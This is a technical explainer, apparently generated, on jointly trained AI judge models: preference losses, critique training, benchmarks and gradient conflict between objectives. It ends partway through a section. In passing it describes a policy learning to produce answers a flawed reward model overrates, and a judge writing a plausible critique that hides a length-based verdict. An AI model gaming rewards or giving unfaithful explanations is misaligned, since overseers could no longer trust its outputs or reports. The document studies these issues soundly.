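# Explanation quality and scoring accuracy in jointly trained judge models

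## What a jointly trained judge is and what its two outputs are worth

A judge model is a language model that rates answers written by AI systems. Developers build judges because human raters are slow and expensive. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes judges being used to rank models against one another, to supply the reward signal while a model trains, and to pick the best of several candidate answers. Training is the most important of these uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer first trains a reward model on human choices and then adjusts a language model so that its answers earn higher rewards. If the reward model consistently overrates some kind of bad answer, the language model will learn to produce it.

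Most reward models output only a number. A jointly trained judge is a single network that learns both to score an answer and to write a critique of it. Whether learning one task makes the judge worse at the other depends partly on how training combines them and partly on what counts as a good score or a good critique.

### Preference data and the score-only reward model

Jointly trained judges learn from preference data. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which annotators see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. Some projects also record how strong the preference is, or ask for a ranking of four or more answers. Each comparison becomes a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The labels are noisy because annotators disagree, and Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on accuracy for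 some older test sets at 60 to 70%. Several of the projects below took their labels or critiques from a larger language model instead of from people.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard recipe for a score-only reward model. Take a pretrained language model and add a small linear layer, a "head", that turns the network's final internal state into a single number r. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, converts two such scores into the probability that a person would choose one answer over the other:

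P(chosen over rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

L_pref = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the model gives the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.2. The gap is 1.0, the preference probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap has size one minus the probability, which is 0.73 for the wrongly ordered pair and 0.27 for the correctly ordered one, so pairs the model still gets wrong have more influence on the updates to its weights.

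The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024) object that bare scores are hard to interpret, and that a model that outputs only scores doesn't use its ability to write.

### Three ways to add a critique

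In one design, used in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024), the judge reads a prompt and an answer, writes a critique with its ordinary language head, and then feeds all three to a separate reward head that outputs a score. Both heads share a backbone, the large stack of layers that does most of the computation. Ankner and colleagues argued that a score-only model has to do all its judging in a single pass through the network, while writing a critique lets a model work through intermediate steps. Yu and colleagues used the same design with critiques that the model had generated itself, keeping only those whose provisional scores agreed with the human labels. *MM-RLHF* (2025) extends the design to multimodal models. In the survey *Sailing by the Stars*, Wu (2025) classifies such judges as "semi-scalar" reward models.

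A second design drops the score head. The judge reads two answers, writes a comparison, and ends with its verdict as text, "A" or "B". A simple parsing rule then extracts the letter, as in *R-Align* (2026). Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) train judges of this kind, usually called generative reward models, in *EnGRICH*. The same head produces both the critique and the verdict, and the verdict is the last few tokens (the word-pieces a language model reads and writes). Developers can also get such a judge without any training, by prompting a general-purpose model to compare two answers.

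In the remaining design, the judge learns to write critiques during training but doesn't write them when scoring. In *Joint Reward Modeling*, Yang, Long and colleagues (2026) trained a judge of image edits with a language head and a score head on one backbone, then removed the language path at scoring time. The hope is that learning to explain improves the backbone's internal representations. Scoring takes no more compute than with an ordinary reward model. An operator can switch the language head back on for diagnosis, but its text doesn't affect the score.

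In the image-editing judge, the score cannot depend on the critique, whereas it could if the critique came first. This matters for anyone who wants to read the critique as an explanation of the score.

### The joint loss

For all three designs the training objective has roughly the same shape, a weighted sum:

L = w_pref · L_pref + w_crit · L_crit

L_crit measures how badly the model predicts a reference critique. Ankner and colleagues fix the first weight at 1 and call the second λ, which they choose by trying several values. Yang and colleagues weight the ranking loss by 1 − α and the critique loss by α, with α = 0.7, so the critique loss gets 2.3 times the weight. Yu and colleagues change the weights during training, shifting from critiques towards scores. They argue that a model gains from long exposure to varied critiques, whereas score prediction overfits quickly. Lambert notes that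 most developers train reward models for a single pass over the data. Weights from different projects are not comparable, because a loss summed over a long critique is larger than one summed over a short critique, even at the same weight.

Joint training predates the current judges. Lambert notes that the 2021 verifiers for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, were trained to predict whether solutions were correct while keeping the original language-modelling loss. That practice did not become the default.

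Both terms in the sum are proxies for what a developer ultimately cares about. The preference loss is a fairly good proxy for accuracy, but the critique loss is a much looser proxy for explanation quality because it only rewards text that resembles the reference text.

### How the critique and the verdict get trained

Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, is the simplest method. The developer collects reference critiques and trains the model to predict them token by token. Human critiques are scarce, so Ankner and colleagues used critiques from Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a much larger model, and Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 write explanations for 200,000 samples. After imitation and before training the reward head, Ankner and colleagues replaced the reference critiques with ones the newly trained model had written, so that the head would learn from the same kind of text it would receive in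 use.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of outputs, one better and one worse. It reuses the Bradley-Terry loss but needs no score head. The score of an output is β · log(π / π_ref), where π is the probability that the model in training gives the output, π_ref is the probability under a frozen reference copy, and β is a constant. Lowering the loss makes the better output relatively more likely. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, apply this to whole judgments, meaning critique and verdict together. For each comparison they sample eight judgments, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B, and grade each for its verdict and its reasoning. Where the eight disagree on the verdict, the best and worst form a training pair. Where all eight are correct, the pair can differ only in the quality of the reasoning, and about 3,000 of their 8,000 pairs are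 of this sort. (The preference in these pairs is between two judgments, which is easy to confuse with the preference between the two answers under judgment.)

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that trains a model on outputs it samples itself. The judge writes several judgments of the same comparison, each judgment gets a reward, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward. Suppose a correct verdict gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and three of four judgments are correct. The average is 0.75, so each correct judgment gets +0.25 and the wrong one gets −0.75. Training then makes every token in the correct judgments more likely and every token in the wrong one less likely. This is outcome-only training, which rewards the verdict and ignores the critique, so a muddled critique that happens to end in the right verdict gets the same +0.25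 as a sound one. If all four verdicts are wrong, every reward equals the average and the group provides no training signal. Li and colleagues change the reward for a correct verdict to 1 + λq, where q is a grade for the critique between 0 and 1, so that correct judgments with better critiques get higher rewards.

### What scoring accuracy measures

Scoring accuracy is the share of held-out answer pairs on which the judge's verdict matches the reference preference, so guessing at random gets about 50%. If the judge outputs scores, its verdict is the answer it scored higher.

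RewardBench, introduced by Lambert and colleagues, consists of 2,985 trios covering chat, deliberately tricky chat, safety and reasoning. In many of them, the two answers differ in a way that can be checked, such as working code against code with a bug. The benchmark has become easy. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports 97.6% for the score-based model Skywork-Reward-V2-8B and 86.8% for Qwen3-32B working as a generative judge. A harder successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), uses new human prompts, and models score about 20 points lower on it on average. Most of its items require picking the best of four answers, so random guessing would score about 25%. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) gives its size as 1,865 items. Skywork's model gets 87.6% on RewardBench 2, and Qwen3-32B gets 73.2%.

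*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a judge's scores respond to small errors and not to style. One of its examples has three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The first correctly says that it illustrates quantum superposition. The second is identical except that it wrongly says "entanglement". The third repeats the error and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. One reward model scored them 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66, so the error lowered the score by only 0.01, while the added clause raised it by 0.19.

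To measure this, Liu and colleagues wrote each right and wrong answer in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting) and compared all nine combinations. "Hard" accuracy covers the cases where the wrong answer has the fancier style. Style still misleads good judges. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces scores for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B of 91.9% on the easy comparisons, 85.7% on the normal ones and 70.1% on the hard ones.

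JudgeBench labels answers by correctness instead of human preference, because Tan and colleagues worried that annotators under time pressure would pick whichever answer looked more plausible. They took difficult questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, sampled several answers to each from one model, and made 350 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A judge sees each pair in both orders and is marked wrong if it contradicts itself, so random guessing would score about 25%. *CLM-as-a-Judge* uses a scoring method that puts chance at 50%, and reports 76.4% for Skywork's model and 61.5% for Qwen3-32B.

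The value of a point of accuracy depends on the benchmark. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top models of the time, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues, by contrast, find that scores on their newer benchmark correlate highly with downstream performance. A developer who gave up good critiques for two more points on the original RewardBench may well have gained no downstream performance.

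### What explanation quality measures

"Explanation quality" covers three properties, and a critique can have some without the others. It can be useful to a reader, such as someone who has to fix the answer. It can agree with the reasons human annotators give. It can also be faithful, meaning that it states what actually produced the verdict.

Suppose a judge compares two answers about Schrödinger's cat, and the correct answer is also the longer one. The judge picks it and writes, "The first answer rightly names superposition. The second confuses this with entanglement and should change the word." A reader could use that critique to fix the second answer, and a physicist would give the same reason for the choice. But suppose the judge picks the longer answer whatever it contains, which someone could check by padding the wrong answer and running the judge again. Then the critique is useful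 and agrees with human reasons, but it is unfaithful because the choice was based on length. A faithful explanation would be that the first answer is longer, which wouldn't help anyone fix the second.

A critique's usefulness can be measured by whether it helps a model improve its answer. When models used critiques from Yu and colleagues' judge to correct flawed reasoning, accuracy rose by 2.5 to 3.2%. Asking people which critiques they prefer is a poor substitute for this test. In the human evaluation in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), the critiques people preferred among three baseline methods led to revisions no better than the others did.

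Agreement with human reasons is easier to count, and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) calls it rationale consistency and bases a training reward on it. Sun and colleagues doubt that matching a reference is good evidence of a critique's quality, because a critique can differ from the reference and still be valid, or resemble it while resting on claims the answers don't support. They grade a critique on soundness (whether its claims are true and its inferences valid), coverage (whether it addresses the issues that matter) and decision support (whether its verified points support the verdict). They combine the grades by geometric mean, so one low grade lowers the result more than it would in an ordinary average. Grades of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, for example, give 0.43 instead of 0.63.

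This standard is stricter than resemblance, but it doesn't establish faithfulness, because a judge could base its verdict on length, then write a flawless argument for it and still pass. Finding out what produced a verdict requires an intervention, such as changing the critique and checking whether the score changes.

### What would count as a trade-off

Suppose three judges are trained from the same base model on the same data. The first has 84% accuracy, and readers can use 60% of its critiques to fix a faulty answer. The second has 80% accuracy and 70% usable critiques, and the third has 79% and 58%. The third judge is worse than the other two on both measures, so its developer could improve both by copying either of their recipes. Switching between the first and second recipes would improve one measure and worsen the other, though a recipe outside these three might improve both.

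The Pareto front is the set of attainable results in which neither scoring accuracy nor critique quality can improve without the other getting worse. A trade-off is movement along that front. A judge below the front is badly tuned and could score more accurately without writing worse critiques. A trade-off might arise from gradient conflict, in which the two losses pull the shared weights in opposing directions, but seeing this conflict during training does not establish where the front lies.

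Bad tuning can look a lot like a trade-off. When Ankner and colleagues trained the reward head on the reference critiques instead of the model's own, accuracy on RewardBench dropped significantly at both model sizes they tried. When they used that judge to pick the best of 16 answers, the win rate of the chosen answers fell by 3.31 percentage points for the smaller judge and 1.56 for the larger. Someone who had trained only that version might have blamed the critique objective. The actual fault was a mismatch between the critiques the head saw in training and those it saw in use, and it went away when they fixed the mismatch. (They also describe their judge as a "Pareto improvement" over score-only models, but they mean that its win rate was at least as high for every number of candidate answers. Critique quality is not one of the axes.)

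Developers can't observe the front directly. They see only the judges that have been trained, so any claim of a trade-off is partly a claim about settings nobody tried. The front also depends on the base model, dataset and training budget, and a larger model, more data or more training may move it outwards. It depends on the measure of explanation quality too. A judge that can't give more faithful explanations without losing accuracy might still be able to give much more useful ones.

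## How two objectives interfere in a shared network

In a jointly trained judge, the preference loss and the critique loss both change the weights of the shared backbone, so a change that improves the critiques can make the scores worse. Most research on this problem is on networks that label photographs, translate text, control robots or solve maths problems. Very little is on judges, and the findings from other networks don't all apply to judges equally well.

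### Gradient conflict

The gradient of a loss gives, for each weight in the network, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. Training moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient, and the learning rate sets how far. The gradient of a joint loss is the weighted sum of the gradients of the individual losses.

The inner product of two gradients, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results, shows whether they are compatible. If it is negative, a small step that follows one gradient alone will raise the other loss. *CRLoMTL* (2026), which proposes a method for training one network on several tasks, describes a negative inner product as a common indicator of conflict.

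Suppose a judge has only two shared weights. The score gradient, meaning the gradient of the preference loss, is (1, 0), and the critique gradient is (−3, 3). Their inner product is 1 × (−3) + 0 × 3 = −3, so they conflict. If the training loss is the preference loss plus w times the critique loss, the combined gradient is (1 − 3w, 3w). For a step so small that the gradients barely change, the preference loss falls by about the learning rate times 1 − 3w, and the critique loss falls by about the learning rate times 18w − 3.

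| w | Combined gradient | Fall in preference loss | Fall in critique loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.7 | −1.2 (a rise) |
| 0.2 | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | (−0.5, 1.5) | −0.5 (a rise) | 6.0 |

The gradients conflict equally in all three rows. At w = 0.2 both losses fall, so the conflict is harmless, but at w = 0.5 the judge gets worse at scoring. Any weight between 1/6 and 1/3 lowers both losses. Such a range exists for any two gradients that don't point in exactly opposite directions, though it can be very narrow.

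### Negative transfer

Negative transfer means that a network performs worse on a task after joint training than it would have after training on that task alone. Detecting it requires training both versions and comparing them on data they haven't seen. Gradient conflict occurs at a single training step and is usually measured on training data, so a judge could go through thousands of conflicting steps and still end up scoring more accurately than a judge trained only to score.

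Conflict might help training. Jeong and Yoon (2025), in *Resolving Token-Space Gradient Conflicts*, describe its role as debated. Most work on multi-task training treats conflict as a main cause of negative transfer, but they cite an argument that it can act as regularization, which stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. They also found that giving each task its own copy of the layers with the most conflict, a direct way to reduce it, led to overfitting in transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

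Negative transfer can also occur when the gradients barely conflict. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) describes a network trained to predict the hardness and electrical resistivity of alloys. Joint training produced negative transfer, yet the average cosine between the two tasks' gradients (their inner product divided by both lengths, which ranges from −1 to 1) was −0.0002, with a spread of 0.028. The paper calls this slight conflict, but the average is hard to distinguish from zero. The amount of data mattered more. The network explained 87% of the variation in hardness with 5,000 resistivity samples but only 76% with 25,000, apparently because the extra resistivity data crowded out hardness, the smaller task.

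Even a clear conflict between gradients can be hard to interpret. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) argues that gradients reveal how two tasks are related only if the tasks share training examples. Otherwise, a difference between the gradients may only reflect a difference in the data. Judge training meets this condition when each answer pair has both a preference label and a critique, but not when the critiques and preferences come from separate datasets.

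### Why the critique can swamp the score

A preference pair provides one comparison, while a 300-token critique provides 300 predictions, each with its own loss. Suppose the average loss per token is 1.5. If the training code sums the token losses, the critique loss is 450, about 650 times the preference loss of 0.69 for a pair the judge scores equally. If the code averages them, the critique loss is 1.5, about twice the preference loss.

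Some training recipes sum the loss over tokens, some average it, and some do both. In *GTA* (2025), Zeng, Sun and colleagues trained a text classifier with a supervised loss summed over tokens and a reinforcement learning loss averaged over the output's length. The sum does little harm there because it covers only a short initial guess, but it would matter a great deal on a full critique.

The way the critique loss is averaged affects how much each critique influences training. If a batch contains one critique of 100 tokens and another of 500, averaging over all 600 tokens gives the longer one five times the influence of the shorter one, so the judge learns mostly from long critiques. Averaging within each critique first gives them equal influence.

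The size of a loss is also only a rough guide to the size of its gradient, which moves the weights. If the gradients of 300 tokens all pointed the same way, their sum would be 300 times as long as one of them. If they pointed in unrelated directions, they would mostly cancel, and the sum would be only about 17 times as long (the square root of 300). Averaging would then make the critique gradient about a seventeenth as long as a single token's gradient, which could leave the critique with too little influence. A developer has to measure the gradients to know which case applies.

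The balance also shifts during training. The score gradient shrinks as the judge gets more pairs right, but the critique loss has a floor because nobody can predict the exact wording of a critique. Suppose the score gradient in the worked example shrinks from (1, 0) to (0.2, 0) while the critique gradient stays the same. A step now lowers the preference loss only if w is below 0.067, so a weight of 0.2, which lowered the loss early in training, now raises it. Yu, Chen and colleagues trained their self-critiquing judge with a schedule that moves weight from critiques to scores. This would counter the drift, although they chose it for other reasons.

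### Curvature

The calculations above assume that the gradients stay the same over the whole step, but real losses curve. With w = 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.1, the step changes the two weights by −0.04 and −0.06, and the preference loss falls by 0.04 to first order. The change in the second weight doesn't affect this estimate, since the score gradient is zero in that direction. But suppose the preference loss is at a minimum in that direction, with a second derivative of 50. The change of 0.06 then adds ½ × 50 × 0.06² = 0.09, so the preference loss rises by 0.05 overall. With a learning rate of 0.01 it would fall by about 0.003, so the same weight on the critique can be safe at one learning rate and harmful at another.

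Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) write in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* that "conflicting gradients are not detrimental on their own". In their account, conflict does harm when the gradients also differ greatly in size and curvature is high. The larger gradient then dominates the step, and the curvature makes the step appear to help that gradient's task more and harm the other less than it does.

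### Gradient surgery and its relatives

Yu, Kumar and colleagues proposed PCGrad, which removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding the gradients together. The steps below apply it to the worked vectors, with both losses weighted equally.

1. Compute the inner product. It is −3, so the gradients conflict. (If it were zero or positive, PCGrad would leave them alone.)
2. Take the score gradient and remove the part that lies along the critique gradient. The squared length of the critique gradient is 18, so the result is (1, 0) − (−3/18) × (−3, 3) = (0.5, 0.5).
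3. Take the original critique gradient and remove the part that lies along the original score gradient, whose squared length is 1. The result is (−3, 3) − (−3/1) × (1, 0) = (0, 3).
4. Add the two results to get (0.5, 3.5), and take a step in the opposite direction.

The projected score gradient (0.5, 0.5) is at right angles to the critique gradient, so following it has no first-order effect on the critique loss. Likewise, following the projected critique gradient (0, 3) has no first-order effect on the preference loss. Following the plain sum of the original gradients, (−2, 3), would raise the preference loss at a rate of 2. After surgery, the preference loss falls at a rate of 0.5 and the critique loss at a rate of 9.

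Yu, Kumar and colleagues proved that for two convex losses and a small enough step, PCGrad reaches either the minimum of the summed loss or a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. They also proved that one PCGrad step leaves the summed loss no higher than an ordinary step does under the conditions of their informal account (enough conflict, unequal gradients, high curvature) and a large enough learning rate. The learning rate must be at least 2/L, where L is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change, but ordinary gradient descent is only guaranteed to make progress below 2/L. The theorem therefore applies only where ordinary gradient descent already risks overshooting. PCGrad may well help at smaller learning rates too, but this result doesn't establish that.

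*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which presents a rival method, argues that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and works well in practice only if the projections happen in random order. The second criticism doesn't apply to a judge trained on two losses, because each gradient is projected only once.

The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) searches directly for a direction that lowers every loss. It uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients. For the vectors in the worked example, this is 0.84 × (1, 0) + 0.16 × (−3, 3) = (0.36, 0.48), which lowers both losses at the same rate, 0.36. MGDA stops when no direction lowers both losses.

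GradNorm adjusts the size of each task's gradient instead of its direction. *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (2026) describes this as a way to balance how fast the tasks train. In the example, the critique gradient is 4.24 times as long as the score gradient, so setting w to 0.24 would make them equally long.

All three methods produce a weighted sum of the two original gradients. The PCGrad step (0.5, 3.5) equals 4 × (1, 0) + 7/6 × (−3, 3), which has the same direction as w = 0.29. MGDA corresponds to w = 0.19. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, proved that PCGrad in general amounts to changing the weights of the losses from step to step. This raises the question of whether a developer could get the same result with one well-chosen, fixed weight.

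### Whether the special methods beat a tuned weight

Scalarization means training on a fixed weighted sum of the losses. Kurin and colleagues compared its simplest form, in which every loss has a weight of 1, with MGDA, PCGrad and several similar methods. They used three image benchmarks (pairs of overlapping digits, 40 attributes of celebrity faces, and street scenes) and two sets of robot tasks, one of 10 and one of 50. They trained the plain sum with the regularization usual for single-task networks, and chose models on validation data rather than test data.

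No special method consistently did better than the plain sum. PCGrad's average on the 50 robot tasks was slightly higher, but the difference wasn't significant. PCGrad also took about 35 times as long as the plain sum per pass through the face data, and more than a week on the 50 robot tasks, compared with about 15 hours. Yu, Kumar and colleagues had reported an improvement of more than 30 percentage points on multi-task robot learning. Kurin and colleagues attribute the weak baseline in that earlier work partly to a lack of reward normalization, a routine step that keeps rewards from different tasks on a similar scale. They suggest that the special methods work largely as regularizers, since these methods delayed overfitting much as standard techniques did.

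Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, traced the whole trade-off curve between two tasks, translating English into French and into Chinese. They deliberately used small models so that the languages would compete for capacity. For the fixed-weight curve, they trained 54 models, covering nine mixtures of the two languages at six learning rates each. They then trained models with MGDA, PCGrad, GradNorm and two other methods, and all of these fell on the fixed-weight curve. In most runs, the weights the methods assigned hardly changed during training, so the methods in effect amounted to fixed weighting.

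Their experiment with French and Romanian, which had about 41 million and 610,000 training examples respectively, gave a more surprising result. The training losses showed a clear trade-off, but it disappeared on test data. A mixture of roughly 30 to 70 gave the best results in both languages, and the special methods, which chose nearly equal weights, did worse. Similarly, if a judge model's preference and critique losses trade off during training, a single weight could still be best for both on new data.

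Xin and colleagues also show that a poorly tuned baseline can easily make another method look better than it is. Changing which three learning rates a researcher tries moved the results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed did. On the face benchmark, published average errors for MGDA ranged from 8.25 to 10.82, while their own tests gave 9.53 for MGDA, 9.35 for PCGrad and 9.23 for a weighted sum.

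These two studies agree about the special methods but not about weights. Kurin and colleagues found equal weights good enough, while Xin and colleagues found that balance mattered, and on the street scenes most of their best models gave one of the two losses a weight below 0.2. The finding from Xin and colleagues is the better guide for judges, because equal weights have no fixed meaning when the critique loss can change 300-fold depending on how it is averaged. But searching for good weights takes many training runs. Training 54 small translation models is feasible, but few developers could train that many large judges. An adaptive method that found a decent weight in one run could therefore be worth using even if it never beat the best fixed weight.

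### Which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

Xin and colleagues note that trying every possible weight would find every point on the Pareto front if the losses were convex. Neural network losses are not convex, so this search could miss some points.

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, analyzed a simple case, a linear network with one shared layer and a separate head for each task. If the shared layer is at least as wide as the number of tasks, every task can reach its lowest possible loss at once. In a narrower layer the tasks compete, and minimizing a weighted sum of their losses can miss part of the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs where no task can improve without another getting worse.

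The reason is easiest to follow when the shared layer passes on a single number. In that case, the weighted sum reaches the whole front only if flipping the signs of some tasks' ideal predictions can leave no two of them negatively correlated. A task's head can make such a flip by multiplying its input by −1. With two tasks this always works, since flipping one turns a negative correlation into a positive one. With three tasks, each flip reverses two of the three correlations, so if all three start negative, at least one stays negative whichever signs are flipped.

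Hu and colleagues confirmed the problem on robot-arm data, using three prediction tasks that fail the condition. They trained 100,000 networks, each with randomly chosen loss weights. The results clustered at the edges of the Pareto front, where a network does well on one or two tasks, and left much of the balanced middle empty. MGDA reached points in that middle.

A judge has two objectives, so in this linear model the limit would not affect it. Real judges are not linear, and their Pareto fronts could still be non-convex. For example, three possible judges might have preference and critique losses of (1, 4), (4, 1) and (2.8, 2.8). None of them is worse than another on both losses, so all three are on the front. But no weighted sum will select the third. At equal weights the first two average 2.5 and the third averages 2.8, and at any other weights one of the first two averages less than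 2.5.

Hu and colleagues also describe a way around this. Running the first judge on a random half of the answers and the second on the rest gives expected losses of (2.5, 2.5), which are lower than the third judge's on both objectives. This may work less well for critiques, because each reader gets a critique from one judge or the other, not an average of the two.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

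The 2022 experiments used small networks and mostly supervised training. Developers now train judges from large language models, often with reinforcement learning. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* that this changes how much tasks interfere. The August 2026 version of their analysis compares supervised fine-tuning with GRPO.

The derivation starts from the fact that GRPO's rewards, measured relative to the group's average, add up to zero. Suppose a model writes two outputs, one right and one wrong, with relative rewards of +1 and −1. The gradient that would make the right output more likely is (5, 1), and the corresponding gradient for the wrong output is (5, −1). GRPO multiplies each gradient by its relative reward and averages the results, which gives ½ × [(5, 1) − (5, −1)] = (0, 1). The large component that the two gradients share cancels, whereas supervised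 training on the right output would use the whole gradient, (5, 1).

Zhu and colleagues derive from this a ceiling on interference, which they define as the size of the expected inner product between two tasks' gradients. The ceiling is the product of the typical lengths of the two full gradients for supervised training, and the product of the typical differences within a group for GRPO. They measured lengths of about 7 for supervised training and differences of about 0.01 for GRPO, so the ceilings are about 50 and 0.0001. The proof assumes that these quantities are bounded and that the data for the two tasks are drawn independently.

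In the experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on maths, science, coding and logic. When it learned the tasks one after another, its average accuracy ended 23.1% below its starting level with supervised training and 24.9% above it with reinforcement learning. The weight changes from different tasks had a cosine similarity of around 0.1 or more with supervised training and around 0.00001 with reinforcement learning. When a separate copy was trained on each task and the weight changes were added together, the combined model kept 94% of the single-task copies' performance with reinforcement learning and 65% with supervised training.

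Forgetting earlier training can't explain the whole collapse, because logic accuracy had by far the largest drop, from 31% to 9%, even though logic came last in the training sequence. The two methods also used different training data, and supervised training used a learning rate about three times as high, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

A bigger problem in applying the result to judges is that its definition of interference ignores the sign of the inner product, so two gradients that help each other count as interfering just as much as two that conflict. In a supplementary analysis, Zhu and colleagues assume that all tasks share one dominant direction and derive that supervised gradients from different tasks have a cosine close to +1, which by the usual definition is the opposite of conflict.

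The collapse also came from training in sequence or merging separate models, whereas a joint loss trains on both objectives together. The closest match in the experiments is training on mixed data, where reinforcement learning no longer showed less negative transfer than supervised training. When all the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter model were trained, separate supervised specialists gained 5.5 points on average and one model trained on the mixture gained 5.2. For reinforcement learning, the gains were 9.3 and 8.9. With a 7-billion-parameter model, mixing raised the supervised gain from 3.8 to 4.7 and lowered the reinforcement learning gain from 6.5 to 5.6. Reinforcement learning still gave better models throughout.

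The independence assumption also fails in a judge, because the critique and the verdict concern the same answers. The analysis does not cover the preference loss either. The gradient of that loss depends on the difference between the gradients of two scores, so whatever the chosen and rejected answers have in common cancels. If the argument carries over, imitating reference critiques would be the main source of large shared gradients in a judge, and the preference loss would add comparatively little.

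Some training recipes combine both kinds of loss in one model. Zeng and colleagues built a classifier that makes a quick guess, reasons about it and then gives a final answer. A supervised loss trains the guess, and GRPO trains the rest. When the two gradients conflict, the training code drops the supervised loss for that step. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 92.5% accuracy on a test of emotions in tweets, against 91.4% for supervised training and 82.5% for GRPO alone. The recipes differ in several ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the conflict rule. The rule would also be harsh for a judge, because keeping only the score gradient on the worked vectors would lower the preference loss at a rate of 1 but raise the critique loss at a rate of 3.

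### Gradient surgery module by module

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, used reinforcement learning to train two language models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on maths and general chat. They found that the gradients of the two domains frequently pointed in opposing directions. Training on the domains in sequence also went badly. Llama's average chat score was −0.1 after training on chat and then maths, compared with 31.0 in the reverse order.

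This seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, but the tasks differ. Zhu and colleagues used four kinds of reasoning with checkable answers, while Cai and colleagues rewarded correct answers in maths and high reward-model scores in chat. A judge that gets one reward for a correct verdict and another for a highly graded critique looks more like Cai and colleagues' setup.

Their remedy applies PCGrad separately to each module of the network, such as the attention block or the feed-forward block of a single layer. Suppose the two gradients have an inner product of −3 in one module and +4 in another. The total over the whole model is +1, so ordinary PCGrad would change nothing, while the modular version would adjust the gradients in only the first module. If the second module's inner product were +1 instead, the total would be −2, and ordinary PCGrad would adjust the gradients in both modules,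 including the one where they agreed.

| Average benchmark score | Plain mixing | Whole-model surgery | Modular surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, maths and chat | 25.9 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| Qwen, maths and chat | 40.4 | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| Llama, maths, chat and instruction following | 27.3 | 30.3 | 32.6 |

With two domains, any kind of surgery produces nearly all of the improvement, and working module by module adds less than a point. The modular version has a clearer lead with three domains. The gains are also uneven. On Llama with two domains, modular surgery raised the average chat score from 23.4 to 32.8, but the maths score fell from 34.1 to 33.5. Where the conflict occurs also seems to matter. Leaving the layer-normalization weights out of the surgery hurt both domains badly, although these weights are a tiny share of the model.

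These results are the best recent evidence that gradient surgery can help a large language model, but they don't overturn the findings of 2022. The plain mixing in the table used equal amounts of maths and chat. Cai and colleagues also tried other proportions on Qwen, and found that even a mixture with 90% maths fell short of a model trained on maths alone, which is negative transfer in the strict sense. But this doesn't show how surgery compares with the best fixed mixture at the best learning rate, the comparison Xin and colleagues made with their 54 models. A better-tuned mixture might close some of the four-point gap.

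## The view that learning to critique improves the scores

Learning to write critiques can also speed up learning to score, when the critique and score gradients have a positive inner product. Suppose a judge's score gradient is (1, 0) and its critique gradient is (3, 3), so their inner product is +3. With a weight of 0.2 on the critique loss, the combined gradient is (1.6, 0.6), and a small step lowers the preference loss at a rate of 1.6, compared with 1 for the score gradient alone.

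It is reasonable to expect the two training objectives to agree somewhat, because a judge has to detect that a proof skips a step before it can either criticize the step or mark the proof down. Researchers who doubt that there is a trade-off also point out that writing a critique first gives the judge more computation before it scores, a benefit that has nothing to do with gradients. Only a judge that writes a critique every time gets that benefit, but better shared features, if critique training produces them, should help even a judge that writes nothing when it scores.

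### More computation before the score

A judge that writes a 300-token critique before scoring makes about 300 more passes through its network, and each pass can build on the text so far, much as a person checking a long sum on paper builds on the steps already written down.

Ankner and colleagues tested this in 2024 on Llama-3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They first trained the judge to imitate critiques by Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, then replaced those critiques with the judge's own, and finally trained the whole network on the joint loss.

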